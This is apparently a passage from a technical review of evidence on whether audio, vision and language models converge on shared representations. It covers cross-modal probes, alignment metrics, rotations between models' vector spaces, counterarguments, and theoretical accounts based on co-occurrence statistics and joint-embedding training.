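In an early test in 2024, Ngo and Kim fitted a linear map between sounds and their names, using ten text models, the largest of which was LLaMA-7B. They took the 100 most common classes, which include harps, fireworks and female speech, from FSD50K, a collection of about 50,000 labelled clips. In each of five random splits, they fitted the map on 70 classes and tested it on the other 30.

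The map, or probe, has two parts, W₁ for text and W₂ for sound. It scores how well a name fits a clip by

similarity = cos(W₁t, W₂s)

where t is the language model's vector for the name, s is the audio model's vector for the clip, and cos is cosine similarity. Fitting adjusts W₁ and W₂ until each clip is closer to its own name than to other names. Ngo and Kim then took clips from the held-out classes and ranked 144 names by similarity to each clip. These were the names of all 100 classes and 44 others. They counted a clip as correct if its name was in the top three, so guessing would succeed 3 times in 144, or 2.08%.

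As a control, they shuffled the text vectors among the names, so that "harp" might get the vector for "bus", and refitted the probe. Shuffling changes which name each vector belongs to but not how the vectors are spread out. The control scored between 1% and 4%, and so did probes fitted to untrained models.

| Audio model | Average over ten text models | With GPT-2 XL | With GloVe word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
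| AudioMAE, no labels | 8% | 10% | 7% |
| AudioMAE, further trained on sound labels | 11% | 13% | 10% |
| PaSST, trained on sound labels | 20% | 25% | 21% |
| PANN, trained on sound labels | 5% | 6% | 5% |

Nearly every combination beat its control. Within each family of language models, the larger version usually did better, but LLaMA-7B did no better than the much smaller GPT-2 XL. When paired with PaSST, GloVe scored about as well as BERT Large and better than the smaller GPT-2, even though it gives each word only one fixed vector, based on which words tend to occur near it. Much of the information the probe uses therefore seems to be available from which words occur together.

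The successes were concentrated in a few classes, mostly human speech and musical instruments. In one split with GPT-2 XL and AudioMAE, the right name was in the top three for 93% of female speech clips, 78% of bass guitar clips and 55% of fireworks clips. Even if the other 24 classes scored zero, the six classes that Ngo and Kim list for that split would bring the average over all 30 to about 12%. The average over all five splits was 10%, so most of the other 24 probably contributed very little.

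Some of these successes may only reflect shared words in the class names. "Female speech" shares a word with "male speech", and "bass guitar" with "acoustic guitar", so a language model would give them similar vectors even if its training text contained nothing about how they sound. But shared words don't explain the result for fireworks, whose two closest training classes were thunder and gunshots in both the language model and the audio model.

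The probe was also much better at getting close to the correct name than at ranking it first. The correct name came first for only 1% to 4% of clips. With GPT-2 XL and PaSST, "bass drum" came first for 2% of bass drum clips but was in the top three for 91%. The top places probably went to "drum kit" and "snare drum", the closest training classes, because the probe had learned to match clips to those names.

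A flexible map might find a match between almost any two sets of vectors, so Ngo and Kim tried a probe that can only rotate or reflect them, as in the Procrustes comparison. With PaSST, the average fell only from 20% to 17%. Most of the match was therefore already present in the distances and angles within each model.

### What sound labels add

Three of the four audio models in the table learned from labels chosen by people, and two of those three matched text better than the fourth, which learned without them. The two versions of AudioMAE give the cleanest comparison because they have the same design and learned from the same recordings. Labels raised their average modestly, from 8% to 11%.

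PaSST's lead is harder to interpret because the model started out as an image classifier and was last trained on the labels of FSD50K, the collection Ngo and Kim used for the test. The held-out classes were new to the probe but probably not to PaSST, which may already have learned to group their clips together. Training on labels evidently doesn't guarantee a good match, since PANN also learned from labels and did worst. Ngo and Kim suggest that PANN did worst because it is a convolutional network or because it takes in the raw sound wave instead of a spectrogram.

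A larger effect appears in work that involves no fitted map. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, measured mutual kNN with ten neighbours between Qwen3 language models and several vision and audio models. For sound, they used 975 captioned clips from AudioCaps and another 975 from Clotho. They let the language model continue each caption and averaged its vectors over the continuation. (They also tested whether asking it to imagine seeing or hearing the scene changes the result, which bears on grounding.)

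The main audio model, BEATs, learns from AudioSet without labels, and it aligned less with the language models than DINOv2 did. But versions of BEATs trained further on AudioSet's labels achieved "much higher alignment". CLAP, an audio counterpart of CLIP that learned from captioned sounds, also aligned much more closely than the self-supervised audio models, as one would expect.

The comparison between BEATs and DINOv2 has two weaknesses. The pictures and sounds come from different collections, so one collection may have better captions or items that are easier to tell apart. The models also learned differently: BEATs learned by predicting hidden parts of a recording, which makes MAE a closer image counterpart than DINOv2. Radzikowski, Modrzejewski and Rokita (2026), in *DINO-A*, write that nobody had previously applied the standard DINO method to general audio classification. They trained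 their version on FSD50K and tested it on classifying sounds, not on alignment with language.

### Larger galleries and better language models

The agreement between audio and language models seems coarse, as it is for vision. Koepke and colleagues compared the language model Gemma-2-9b with Dasheng, an audio encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of recordings, on up to 100,000 captioned clips from LAION-Audio-630k. Mutual kNN fell as the gallery grew when they counted a small, fixed number of neighbours, but was stable when they counted the closest 1% of clips.

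They also checked whether better language models align more closely with Dasheng, and found a slight rise for video but essentially none for audio. The audio result is more surprising than the fall in larger galleries, because they measured it on about 1,000 clips, and at that level of detail the trend does appear for pictures. They suggest that the audio captions may be too terse, since a caption with little information limits agreement whichever language model processes it.

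That may be part of the reason, but brevity alone would probably not remove the trend, since it appeared with the short Wikipedia captions. In the picture tests by Herbst and colleagues, caption quality seemed to matter more than length, and the same may be true for audio. Testing this would require longer and more careful descriptions of the same clips.

Another possibility is that general language ability is the wrong thing to measure. Mashiah and colleagues measured alignment between 24 text models and 15 audio encoders, using mutual kNN with 50 neighbours, and related it to three properties of the text models. One was a loss that measures how well a model groups rewordings of the same caption together and keeps other captions apart, with its sign reversed so that higher is better.

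| Property of the text model | Rank correlation with alignment, Clotho | Rank correlation with alignment, AudioCaps |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.05 | −0.08 |
| Amount of training text | −0.19 | −0.22 |
| Recognising reworded captions | 0.92 | 0.80 |

Neither a text model's size nor the amount of its training text predicted how well it aligned with audio. Sentence encoders, which learn to give related sentences similar vectors, aligned better than next-word predictors many times their size. But the loss used rewordings of the test captions, so the correlation may partly reflect that some text models represent short captions better than others.

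These results are compatible with the gains from size that Ngo and Kim found within families. Wang and colleagues also found that larger Qwen3 models aligned more closely with BEATs when asked to imagine hearing the scene. Larger models of the same kind may well align better with audio, with differences between kinds of model hiding this when all the models are compared together.

### Speech, music and environmental sound

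Most of the audio results mix different kinds of sound. AudioCaps and Clotho contain mainly everyday scenes, and 10 of the 15 audio encoders in the study by Mashiah and colleagues come from families built for speech. None of these studies includes a separate alignment score for a music collection, so the evidence on music comes mostly from the instrument classes in FSD50K.

*The Indra Representation Hypothesis for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the only separate result on speech. The researchers compared six speech models with the text model RoBERTa on TIMIT, in which 630 people each read ten sentences aloud. They replaced each item's vector with a list of its angular distances to all the other items, then matched recordings to sentences by comparing the lists. They used CLAP to score how well the matches fitted. The lists generally gave better matches than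 the original vectors, but the gains were smaller than for pictures and captions, which the researchers attribute to weaker audio models.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. All six speech models got exactly the same score, 0.578, when recordings were matched to sentences and the top five matches were scored. One would expect this if the method returned nearly the same sentences for every recording, whichever model produced the vectors. The original vectors are also a weak baseline, because nothing aligns the coordinates of two separately trained models.

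Comparing speech models with language models also tests something different from comparing models of other sounds. The text in TIMIT is a transcript of the words, not a description of what the recording sounds like, so a speech model has to represent what the words mean to match a language model's representations. For captions of barking and thunder, an audio model has to represent what made the sound. A model could do well on one comparison and badly on the other.

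### Why might the agreement with audio be weaker?

The effect of sound labels is the most useful evidence here because only the audio model changed. The label-trained versions of BEATs aligned much better than the original with the same language models, on the same clips and captions. So the captions must contain enough information to allow more agreement than the original reached. Terse captions may still limit how well any audio model can align, but they can't fully explain the original's poor alignment.

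Wang and colleagues suggest that models such as BEATs learn low-level patterns of frequency, rhythm and timbre, which correspond less directly to words than do the objects and scenes that DINOv2 represents. According to *From Objectives to Applications* (2026), a review of self-supervised audio models, models trained on audio alone learn regularities in the sound itself, while training with paired text or pictures moves them towards meanings shared across modalities.

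The gain from labels fits this explanation, but labels could help in two ways. They may teach a model to ignore acoustic details that captions leave out, such as a dog's distance from the microphone. They may also add human categories that the recordings alone would not have revealed. DINOv2 aligns well with language without any labels, so labels can't be necessary in general. An audio model trained like DINOv2 on a comparable amount of data would help distinguish these possibilities.

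The amount of data could matter too. DINOv2 learned from 142 million pictures, while AudioSet has about two million clips, a large gap even though a clip and a picture are not equivalent units. Model size is a less likely cause, at least for some pairs, since AudioMAE and the base version of DINOv2 both have about 86 million parameters. Labels improved BEATs without adding new recordings, so a shortage of recordings is not the only obstacle, but more recordings might have a similar effect to labels.

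Finally, sound and text may have less in common than pictures and text. A caption usually names the source of a sound, but the recording often leaves it uncertain. Frying food, for example, can sound like rain. Language models may also represent sounds partly through how their sources look. Wang and colleagues found that, at most model sizes, Qwen3's default representations of sound captions were closer to those it produced when prompted to imagine seeing the scene than when prompted to imagine hearing it. CLAP's higher alignment shows that sounds and captions share more than BEATs captures, but CLAP was trained on matched pairs, so its alignment doesn't show that models trained separately could learn the same structure.

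On current evidence, the way audio models are trained probably explains a good part of the gap. It is unknown how much of the gap would remain with better training, more data and richer captions.

### Vision and audio

There is very little direct evidence on whether vision and audio models share structure. Most work on this pair trains the models to produce matching representations. In *VeS* (2025), for example, researchers left DINOv2 unchanged and trained an audio encoder to match its representations of video frames. *Can Sound Replace Vision in LLaVA With Token Substitution?* (2025) compares audio encoders that learned to match pictures with others that learned from text. Such work shows that training can link sound and vision, but not that a link forms without training for it.

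PaSST trains better on sound when it starts from an image classifier, which hints that audio and vision models share structure. But spectrograms are also images with edges and textures, so an image network's early layers could help even if the two models represented dogs or trains in completely different ways.

Even if vision and audio models each agree with language models, they do not necessarily agree with each other. A vision model and a language model might both separate indoor from outdoor scenes, while an audio model and the same language model both separate speech from music. The vision and audio models would then each score above chance against the language model without agreeing much with each other.

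The data for a direct test already exist. The clips in AudioCaps come from YouTube videos, so the same event can supply a picture, a sound and a caption. Researchers could compare each pair of modalities on the same events, using models trained without labels or matched pairs. This would also remove the difference between collections that complicates the comparison of BEATs with DINOv2.

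## Can one model's representations be translated into another's?

A similarity score measures how well two models agree about items whose pairing is already known. To test translation instead, researchers use some of the items to fit a map that converts one model's vectors into the other's, then check whether it works on the rest. If it does, the models share structure that can be used to make predictions about new items. The evidence is stronger when the map is simple and needs few pairs, because a flexible map fitted on many pairs can memorise them.

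Gideoni and colleagues illustrate the difference with a 2013 experiment in which a linear map between English and Spanish word vectors also translated words that were not used to fit it. If the two languages had shared no structure, the map would have worked like a dictionary, translating only the words it was fitted on.

They also prove when an exact map exists. If two models give the same inner product for every pair of items, a linear map that preserves all distances takes one set of vectors to the other. A general linear map, which can also stretch some directions, exists if and only if every weighted sum that cancels out in the first model also cancels out in the second:

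if Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ = 0, then Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ = 0

Here vᵢ and wᵢ are the two models' vectors for concept i. If "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" in the first model, it must do so in the second. But Kornblith and colleagues showed that a linear map can produce almost any arrangement when the neurons outnumber the items. A good fit on the items used to fit the map is therefore weak evidence, and the map has to be tested on held-out items.

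### A trained layer between two frozen models

*Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, Castricato and colleagues, 2022) connected image encoders to GPT-J, a text-only language model with 6 billion parameters, and left both unchanged. Only a linear layer was trained, using captioned pictures from a collection of about three million. It turned image vectors into vectors that GPT-J received in place of words. GPT-J could then caption new pictures and answer questions about them roughly as well as in systems where the image encoder or language model had also been trained for the task.

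Three encoders were equally good at conveying properties such as whether an animal is large or small: BEIT, which learned from pictures alone; a classifier trained on category labels; and CLIP. BEIT was worse than the other two at conveying the animal's exact category, such as hippo or elephant.

This is fairly weak evidence of shared structure. Even the layer for BEIT has about 4 million adjustable weights (1,024 × 4,096). GPT-J can also add plausible details, so if the image vectors convey a beach, its output may mention a sandcastle that they did not convey. Koepke and colleagues point to later studies in which networks worked together even though their internal representations did not match.

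### Matching classes without any pairs

At the other extreme, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, used no known pairs, only the distances within each model. The caption-matching method of Maniparambil and colleagues, by contrast, started from 320 known pairs. Lu and colleagues did not fit a map, but they still needed pairs, because their lists of distances can be compared only if the items are in the same order in both modalities.

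They averaged a vision model's vectors over the pictures in each class, and a language model's vectors over several phrases naming each class. They then looked for the assignment π of names to classes that makes the two sets of distances as similar as possible:

minimise Σᵢⱼ (Xᵢⱼ − Y_π(i)π(j))²

Xᵢⱼ is the distance between classes i and j in the vision model, and Y contains the distances between class names in the language model. Ten classes can be assigned to ten names in 3,628,800 ways, few enough to check them all. Most of the models tested had accuracy above the 10% expected by chance. The best DINOv2 result was 80% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on CINIC-10, two ten-class datasets.

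Larger sets are much harder to match. Schnaus and colleagues got accurate matches mostly for fewer than 40 classes, and only for subsets they had selected from collections of 100. They selected the classes whose distances agreed best between the two models. The result shows that such subsets exist, but finding them this way requires already knowing the correct pairing. They say that existing models cannot yet be matched for arbitrary sets of concepts.

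Part of the difficulty is computational. In one ten-class test, a standard approximate method assigned only 38% of the classes correctly, while the best possible assignment was correct for all of them. But finding the best assignment quickly becomes impractical as the number of classes grows.

In their most demanding test, an algorithm sorted the CIFAR-10 pictures into ten clusters, again without class labels, and the matching method then named each cluster. With DINOv2, 51% of the pictures got the right name. This is far worse than an ordinary classifier but well above chance for a method that used no labelled pictures.

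Some of this agreement may be superficial. When Schnaus and colleagues shuffled pictures and captions, agreement with language fell even for networks with random weights and for raw pixel values. They suggest this is because related classes often have similar colours, such as the green landscapes behind animals. Koepke and colleagues also object that matching without pairs has worked only in restricted settings. A method by Jha and colleagues (2025) translates without pairs, but only between text embeddings, so it doesn't test whether vision and language share structure.

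### Rotating word vectors between models

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) translate vectors that describe what would make a model produce a particular word, whereas the vectors discussed so far describe how a model encodes an input.

A language model scores each possible next word t by comparing its final internal state with a fixed vector for that word, uₜ. To find out how an earlier layer affects this score, one calculates the Jacobian J, a table of how much each number in the final state changes when each number in the earlier layer changes slightly. Murphy and Brostow average this table over 256 passages of text and calculate

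vₜ = Jᵀuₜ

The result is the direction in which a small change at the earlier layer most increases the model's tendency to produce word t, at that position or later. The collection of these vectors is called the model's J-space.

The map from model A to model B is a rotation, fitted on words that both models have after subtracting each model's average vector, as in the Procrustes comparison. If the models differ in width, the map first drops the directions that have no counterpart. It cannot stretch anything, so it can work only if the two models arrange their words at similar angles.

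Representations can be translated well between language models. Murphy and Brostow fitted rotations on 6,000 words for 56 pairings of models from different families, then tested them on 300 other words. They checked whether each translated vector made the intended word more likely, and also compared its effects on about 2,500 other words with those of the receiving model's own vector. For example, a vector for "dog" should also raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". The rank correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.72 in late layers, compared with 0.78 for the best unrestricted linear map and about 0 for a rotation fitted on shuffled words.

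Murphy and Brostow ran the cross-modal test with Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, and Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about pictures. They used 1,446 words to fit a rotation from Llama's vectors to Qwen3-VL's. They then subtracted Llama's "dog" vector from its "elephant" vector, rotated the difference, and added it to Qwen3-VL's internal vectors for the patches of a dog photograph. Qwen3-VL answered that the picture showed an elephant.

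The effect was also local. They put two dog photographs side by side and added the rotated vector only to the patches on one side. Across 24 pairs of objects and four source models, Qwen3-VL reported the new object on that side alone in 92% of tests. The figure was 90% when they replaced that half with a real photograph of the new object, and 0% when they used a rotation fitted on shuffled words.

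They ran a similar test on SDXL, an image generator, by adding rotated vectors to its encoding of the prompt. The table shows how often the new object appeared in the answer or in the generated picture.

| Vector added | Qwen3-VL, whole picture | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| The receiving model's own | 99% | 89% |
| From a language model, by unrestricted linear map | 84% | 66% |
| From a language model, by rotation | 87% | 55% |
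| From GloVe, by rotation | 51% | 43% |

The results for GloVe suggest that word statistics alone account for much of the effect. The comparison for Qwen3-VL is a little unfair to GloVe, whose vectors have only 300 dimensions. When Murphy and Brostow limited the language models' vectors to the same size, the rotation's success rate fell from 87% to 74%, still well above GloVe's 51%.

The added vector conveys more to Qwen3-VL than the new object's name. Murphy and Brostow tested this with questions that didn't name the object, such as whether it had wheels or could fly. When the right answers for the old and new objects differed, Qwen3-VL gave the new object's answer 74% of the time, compared with at most 21% when the new word was written in the prompt instead. But the vector also made Qwen3-VL report the new object in 26% of plain grey images, so it sometimes overrides the picture.

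A more important reservation is that Qwen3-VL learned from pictures paired with text, so it already linked image patches to words. Its vision encoder has no vocabulary, so Murphy and Brostow got a "dog" vector there by tracing the effect of the image patches through the language part of the model to the words of its answer. The encoder's ordinary patch vectors, averaged over captioned pictures, had no detectable similarity to the language models' vectors before any map was fitted. The experiment shows that a text-only model's word vectors fit the link that Qwen3-VL's training had built, but not that vision and language arrive at the same structure separately.

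### Image classifiers that never received text

Murphy and Brostow addressed this problem with 19 ImageNet classifiers, which output one of 1,000 class numbers and never receive text. Each class takes the place of a word. They fitted rotations on just under 600 classes and their names, then tested the rotations on 120 other classes. They left classes closely related to the test classes out of the fitting.

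Adding a language model's rotated vector to a classifier's image patches raised the odds of the intended class about twentyfold relative to the other classes. In log odds, this was only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vector. The figure was 20% in the opposite direction, from classifier to language model. The effect was positive for all 437 pairs of models in both directions, but it was imprecise. Closely related classes also received about two thirds of the increase, and the intended class rose more than all its relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance.

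The classifiers had also learned human categories from their labels. When Murphy and Brostow added a simple classifier to DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn without labels, the resulting J-spaces matched language models less well than those of the same networks with randomised internal layers. The DINO models' ordinary vectors still aligned with language.

It isn't clear why a rotation does nearly as well as an unrestricted linear map. Murphy and Brostow show that the normalisation step in these networks fixes the angles within each model, but this can't make two models agree. Balestriero and LeCun proved that one kind of training determines representations up to a rotation, though most of the models here were trained in other ways.

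### The case against a linear map

*Vision-Language Models Fail to Generalize Across Modalities* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026, ICLR) argues that no linear map can align vision and language representations. The same researchers give the details in their later paper on persistent misalignment.

Gideoni and colleagues use analogies to argue that no linear map can exist between the representations of text models and vision models. In many language models, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen", and a linear map would preserve such analogies. The team collected pictures for 746 concepts and tested 15,455 analogies. The right concept was among the ten closest to the resulting vector more than 75% of the time for every text model, but less than 45% of the time for every vision model.

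This doesn't quite follow. The theorem is about exact equalities, and analogies hold only approximately even in text. Whether a linear map exists also depends on its direction. An analogy that holds in text but not in vision rules out a linear map from text to vision, but vision-language models map from vision to text. The proof that shared analogies are not enough uses an example in which one model has a single number per concept and the other has that number plus an extra one. No linear map from the first model to the second gets the extra number right, but a map from the second to the first can just drop it. The chosen concepts also put vision models at a disadvantage, since they include "unreasonable" and "smartest", which are hard to photograph.

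Their other argument is stronger because it tests translation directly. They trained a layer to connect an image classifier to a language model, but removed every picture and caption of certain concepts, such as zebras and pizzas, from the layer's training data. Each model had already learned these concepts separately. If the two spaces had the same structure, a layer trained on other animals should also work for zebras.

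| System | Held-out concept recognised | With full training data |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, writing captions | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| Small model, choosing among 1,000 texts | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| LLaVA, with 7 billion parameters, describing pictures | 21.5% | 87.3% |

More flexible connecting layers did no better in the small models. The higher figure for LLaVA may be partly due to examples that the filtering missed. In an early run, the filter missed about 20 examples with "tooth brush" written as two words, and LLaVA recognised toothbrushes much more often as a result.

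Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues, in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, got a more positive result with a similar design. They also trained only the connection between an image encoder and a language model, but withheld evidence about broader categories, such as "animal" for a picture of a dog. The combined model could still identify these categories. This task is easier because the language model has already learned that a dog is an animal, so the connection only has to convey "dog". The result doesn't show that the connection would work for an object absent from its training.

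### Do these results conflict?

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Gideoni and colleagues reject only full equivalence between the two representations, and Murphy and Brostow claim only that a rotation approximately maps one onto the other. Both papers rely on much the same theorem, that a rotation maps one model's representations exactly onto another's only if the two models' similarity tables match, apart from overall scale. Neither paper finds an exact match.

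The most striking success and the most striking failure also come from different kinds of model. Qwen3-VL had already learned to connect pictures with words, whereas Gideoni and colleagues started from an image classifier and a language model that had never been connected. It is fairer to compare their result with Murphy and Brostow's results for text-free classifiers, where translation was weak and often got only the general category right. One of the failures in the LLaVA experiment looks similar, since the model described a zebra as a "black and white striped giraffe", getting the shape and stripes right but not the name.

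The studies also define success differently. Murphy and Brostow count any rise in the correct class's score relative to the others, while Gideoni and colleagues require the model to name the object. The second standard is harder to meet, partly because a layer trained on captions may be biased towards names it has already learned to produce. Ngo and Kim's audio probe also seemed biased towards the names it was fitted on.

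When the full training data included zebras and the other held-out concepts, a single linear layer was enough for the small model to recognise most of them, so a usable linear map exists. But training on other concepts failed to produce a map that worked for zebras. That could mean that vision and language don't share enough structure, as Gideoni and colleagues believe, or that captions of everyday scenes contain too few kinds of object to determine the map. One could test this by fitting a rotation on several hundred class names, as Murphy and Brostow did, and checking how highly "zebra" ranks among all the names for pictures of zebras.

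## Why would models trained on different senses converge?

Training a model on one modality doesn't reward it for agreeing with models of other modalities, so the agreement must come from something the models have in common. Huh and colleagues argue that training leaves fewer and fewer workable representations, and that the remaining ones reflect the world that produced the data. Balestriero and LeCun, and Mashiah and colleagues, have since proved versions of this idea for particular training methods. Zhang and colleagues propose that models converge on the structure of language instead.

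### Three pressures towards agreement

Models may converge partly because they have to do many tasks well. Each task and training example is a constraint, so fewer representations are good enough for a hundred tasks than for ten. Huh and colleagues count both next-word prediction and filling in hidden patches of a picture as many tasks at once. They predict that general-purpose models will have more similar representations than specialised ones. For example, a model that predicts protein structure and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common.

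Another pressure toward convergence is model capacity. Suppose one representation is best for a given training objective. Small networks may be unable to express it, so each learns a different approximation, while larger networks can get closer to it. Larger models should then have more similar representations, even if their tasks and data stay the same.

Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data, and that this tendency grows with size. Techniques such as penalising large weights contribute to it, but they argue that it exists even without these. Larger models should then converge on the same simple solution rather than becoming more varied, even though a large network can fit the same data in many complicated ways.

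Capacity and simplicity both predict more agreement among larger models, so an upward trend with size cannot distinguish between them. The argument also has a gap when the models are trained on different modalities. The three pressures narrow the solutions to each model's own problem, but predicting words and recognising altered photographs are different problems, so even if each has a single best solution, the two solutions could differ. Huh and colleagues use co-occurrence to explain why they would coincide.

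### The argument from co-occurrence

Their proof concerns an idealised world that consists of a sequence of separate events. It has five steps:

1. Some events tend to happen close together. Let P(a, b) be the probability that two events from the same short window of time are a and b, and let P(a) and P(b) be how common each event is overall. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the two: PMI(a, b) = ln[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))].
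2. Each event produces exactly one observation in each modality, and no two events produce the same one. An event a might produce the picture x_a and the caption y_a.
3. A contrastive learner receives two observations and has to tell whether they came from the same window or from random points in time. It uses the inner product of their vectors as its estimate of the log odds that they came from the same window.
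4. If a share p of the training pairs come from the same window, the correct log odds are ln[pP(a, b) / ((1 − p)P(a)P(b))]. This equals PMI(a, b) + ln[p/(1 − p)], and the second term is the same for every pair. A perfect learner's inner products are therefore PMI plus a constant.
5. Because observations match events one to one, two pictures occur together exactly as often as the events behind them, and so do two captions. The vision model and the language model therefore learn the same table, apart from the constant.

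For example, suppose sky blue and white each make up a tenth of all events, and the probability of finding them together is 0.02. If they occurred independently, it would be 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. Their PMI is therefore ln(0.02/0.01) = ln 2, or about 0.69. If half the training pairs come from the same window, the constant is zero, and both models should give the two colours an inner product of about 0.69.

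The argument works only if vectors with the required inner products exist. Huh and colleagues prove that they do if different events never co-occur more often than chance, all pairs of different events co-occur to a similar degree, and each event co-occurs with itself often enough. These conditions, which they call "somewhat strict", would rule out the example above, but they aren't necessary for suitable vectors to exist.

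### When one word covers two colours

Suppose that navy also makes up a tenth of events, that each colour appears alongside itself with probability 0.04, and that the text uses "blue" for both sky blue and navy. The text model then has one word for two of the vision model's colours, and that word covers a fifth of all events.

| Pair of colours | Joint probability | PMI from pictures | PMI from text |
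|---|---|---|---|
| Sky blue and white | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Navy and white | 0.005 | −0.69 | 0.22 |
| Sky blue and navy | 0.005 | −0.69 | 0.81 |
| Sky blue and sky blue | 0.04 | 1.39 | 0.81 |

For "blue" and "white", the joint probability in text is 0.02 + 0.005 = 0.025, and chance would give 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The ratio is 1.25, so the PMI is 0.22. The text model does not capture that white goes with one blue and not with the other. It also treats the two blues as identical, although they appear together in pictures less often than chance.

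The proof does not apply here because step 2 fails. A richer vocabulary would help, but training on more text of the same kind would not, since the model may already have learned the text's statistics perfectly. Pictures also merge events, such as two birthday parties that differ only in whose birthday it is. If both text and pictures merge events, models could still agree on broad distinctions while disagreeing on fine ones, which is roughly what Koepke and colleagues found in large galleries.

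The proof also assumes that "close together" means the same thing in both modalities. Sky blue and white appear next to each other in many photographs, but people rarely write down the colour of the sky. If the two models learn from different pairs of events, their tables can differ even without any merging.

### Joint-embedding models and the choice of pairs

Balestriero and LeCun made the choice of pairs the centre of their theory, which they published in October 2026. It concerns joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. A JEPA learns from pairs of inputs that count as two views of the same thing, such as two crops of a photograph. It learns to predict the vector of one view from the vector of the other, without having to reproduce pixels or words. In the version they study, training simply pulls the two vectors together:

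loss = average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² + Ω(f)

The encoder could make the first term zero by giving every input the same vector. The second term, Ω, prevents this by keeping the vectors spread out.

They prove that JEPAs trained separately on different modalities learn the same representation, up to a rotation, under two conditions. The training pairs must link the same states of the world equally often in every modality, and the loss must have only one best solution, apart from rotations. If every state of the world has its own picture and its own caption, the picture and caption are two labels for that state. Writing the loss in terms of states removes the labels, so both encoders minimise the same function. Balestriero and LeCun prove the second condition for a JEPA whose spreading term makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives them equal variance, provided there is a gap between the directions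 it keeps and those it drops.

If the pairs differ between modalities, there is a limit on how far apart the two representations can be:

distance after the best rotation ≤ (2√2/δ) × ‖K₁ − K₂‖

K₁ and K₂ are tables of how strongly each modality's pairs link the states of the world, and δ is the size of the gap. The distance is the root-mean-square distance between matching vectors. The limit is loose, because the actual distance never exceeded 18% of it in 300 randomly generated worlds.

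Under this theory, two views are good if they share only the scene, as two descriptions of it do. Two crops of one photograph are bad views because they also share its lighting and viewpoint, and two masked copies of one sentence are bad views because they also share its wording. A model may use some of its dimensions to represent these extra details, and no rotation can match those dimensions to anything in the other modality.

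The theory allows a scene to have many pictures and captions, but each must identify the scene. Using the word "blue" for two colours breaks that assumption, just as it breaks the PMI proof. DINOv2 also learned from crops, which are bad views by this definition. Balestriero and LeCun used DINOv2 as the vision model in most of their experiments, and they acknowledge that none of the experiments fully meets the theorem's conditions.

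### Testing good views

In one experiment, researchers trained text models of the same design on five captions for each of 29,000 Flickr pictures. They then measured the models' mutual kNN with DINOv2 on 1,000 other pictures and captions.

| How the text model learned | Mutual kNN with DINOv2 |
|---|---|
| Two captions of the same picture as a pair | 0.232 |
| Two masked pieces of one caption as a pair | 0.132 |
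| Next-word prediction, one caption at a time | 0.122 |
| Next-word prediction, two captions of a picture joined together | 0.132 |

The model in the last row, a control, also had access to which captions belonged together, but it gained little from reading them in sequence. The improvement seems to come from training a model to give such captions similar vectors.

A smaller experiment with videos varied the training pairs for both the image model and the text model. Mutual kNN was 0.067 when both models learned from good views, 0.059 when only the text model did, 0.043 when only the image model did and 0.039 when neither did. However, DINOv2 agreed more with an image model trained on crops than with one trained on different frames of a video. This supports the idea that models agree when they learn from similar kinds of pairs, even if those pairs are bad views.

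The largest experiments used web pictures with three texts each. A good-view model reached 0.109 on the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs after 21.6 million training samples. Next-word prediction with the same design reached 0.111 after 900 million, hence the 42-fold saving in samples. The saving in text was 14-fold, because each good-view sample included all three texts. Both savings may be overstated, because Balestriero and LeCun did not score earlier versions of the next-word model, which could have reached 0.11 sooner. A cleaner comparison, between smaller models trained on equal numbers of samples, gave 0.108 for good views and 0.071 for next-word prediction.

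With 900 million samples, the 109-million-parameter good-view model scored 0.184, higher than Qwen2.5-72B and every other language model tested. The same design trained on the same texts scored only 0.111 with next-word prediction and 0.088 with bad views, so the texts alone do not explain the result. Another run with a stronger spreading term scored 0.121.

Alignment fell from 0.107 to 0.060 when Balestriero and LeCun replaced the two texts written by an image-captioning model with a paraphrase written without access to the picture. Much of the good-view model's lead over language models may therefore depend on visual information. This does not affect the comparisons between training methods, since every method used the same texts.

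They also tested whether the spaces differ mainly by a rotation. They trained a decoder to write captions from text vectors, then gave it picture vectors from DINOv2, converted by a map fitted on 30,000 Flickr pairs. On Flickr, an unrestricted linear map did slightly better than a rotation, scoring 0.531 against 0.504 on CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions. On COCO, which was not used to fit either map, the rotation scored 0.802 and the unrestricted map 0.635. The theory predicts this, but a rotation is also less able to fit quirks of the Flickr pictures, so it might have transferred better anyway.

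### Altered copies of the same input

Mashiah and colleagues reached a similar result in November 2026 for augmentation-based training, in which a model learns to give altered copies of the same input similar vectors and to keep the vectors of different inputs apart. They use a standard loss called InfoNCE. They prove that a version of CKA that emphasises near neighbours must be high if both unimodal losses are low enough, and cannot be high if either loss is high enough.

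The first proof compares both models with a common reference, a table of which meanings the alterations link. If both models have a low loss, their similarity tables must be close to this reference and therefore to each other. The proof requires alterations of pictures and of text to link the same meanings, and it isn't obvious why cropping a photograph and rewording a sentence would do that.

The proof also assumes what Balestriero and LeCun call good views, meaning that an alteration replaces every detail specific to the modality, such as lighting or wording. The guarantee requires very low losses as well. With the main settings Mashiah and colleagues use to illustrate it, their formula guarantees nothing if either loss is more than about 11% of the way from its best possible value to its worst.

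In a controlled experiment, image and text encoders were trained on COCO, using crops and flips of the pictures and captions reworded by a language model. Alignment between the two encoders rose when both minimised the loss, and fell to about chance when either maximised it. The fall is expected, because maximising the loss trains a model to pull altered copies of the same input apart. The more informative result is that an image encoder trained on altered copies aligned better with text models than encoders trained on COCO's labels did, even when the text model was BERT, which had not learned from altered copies.

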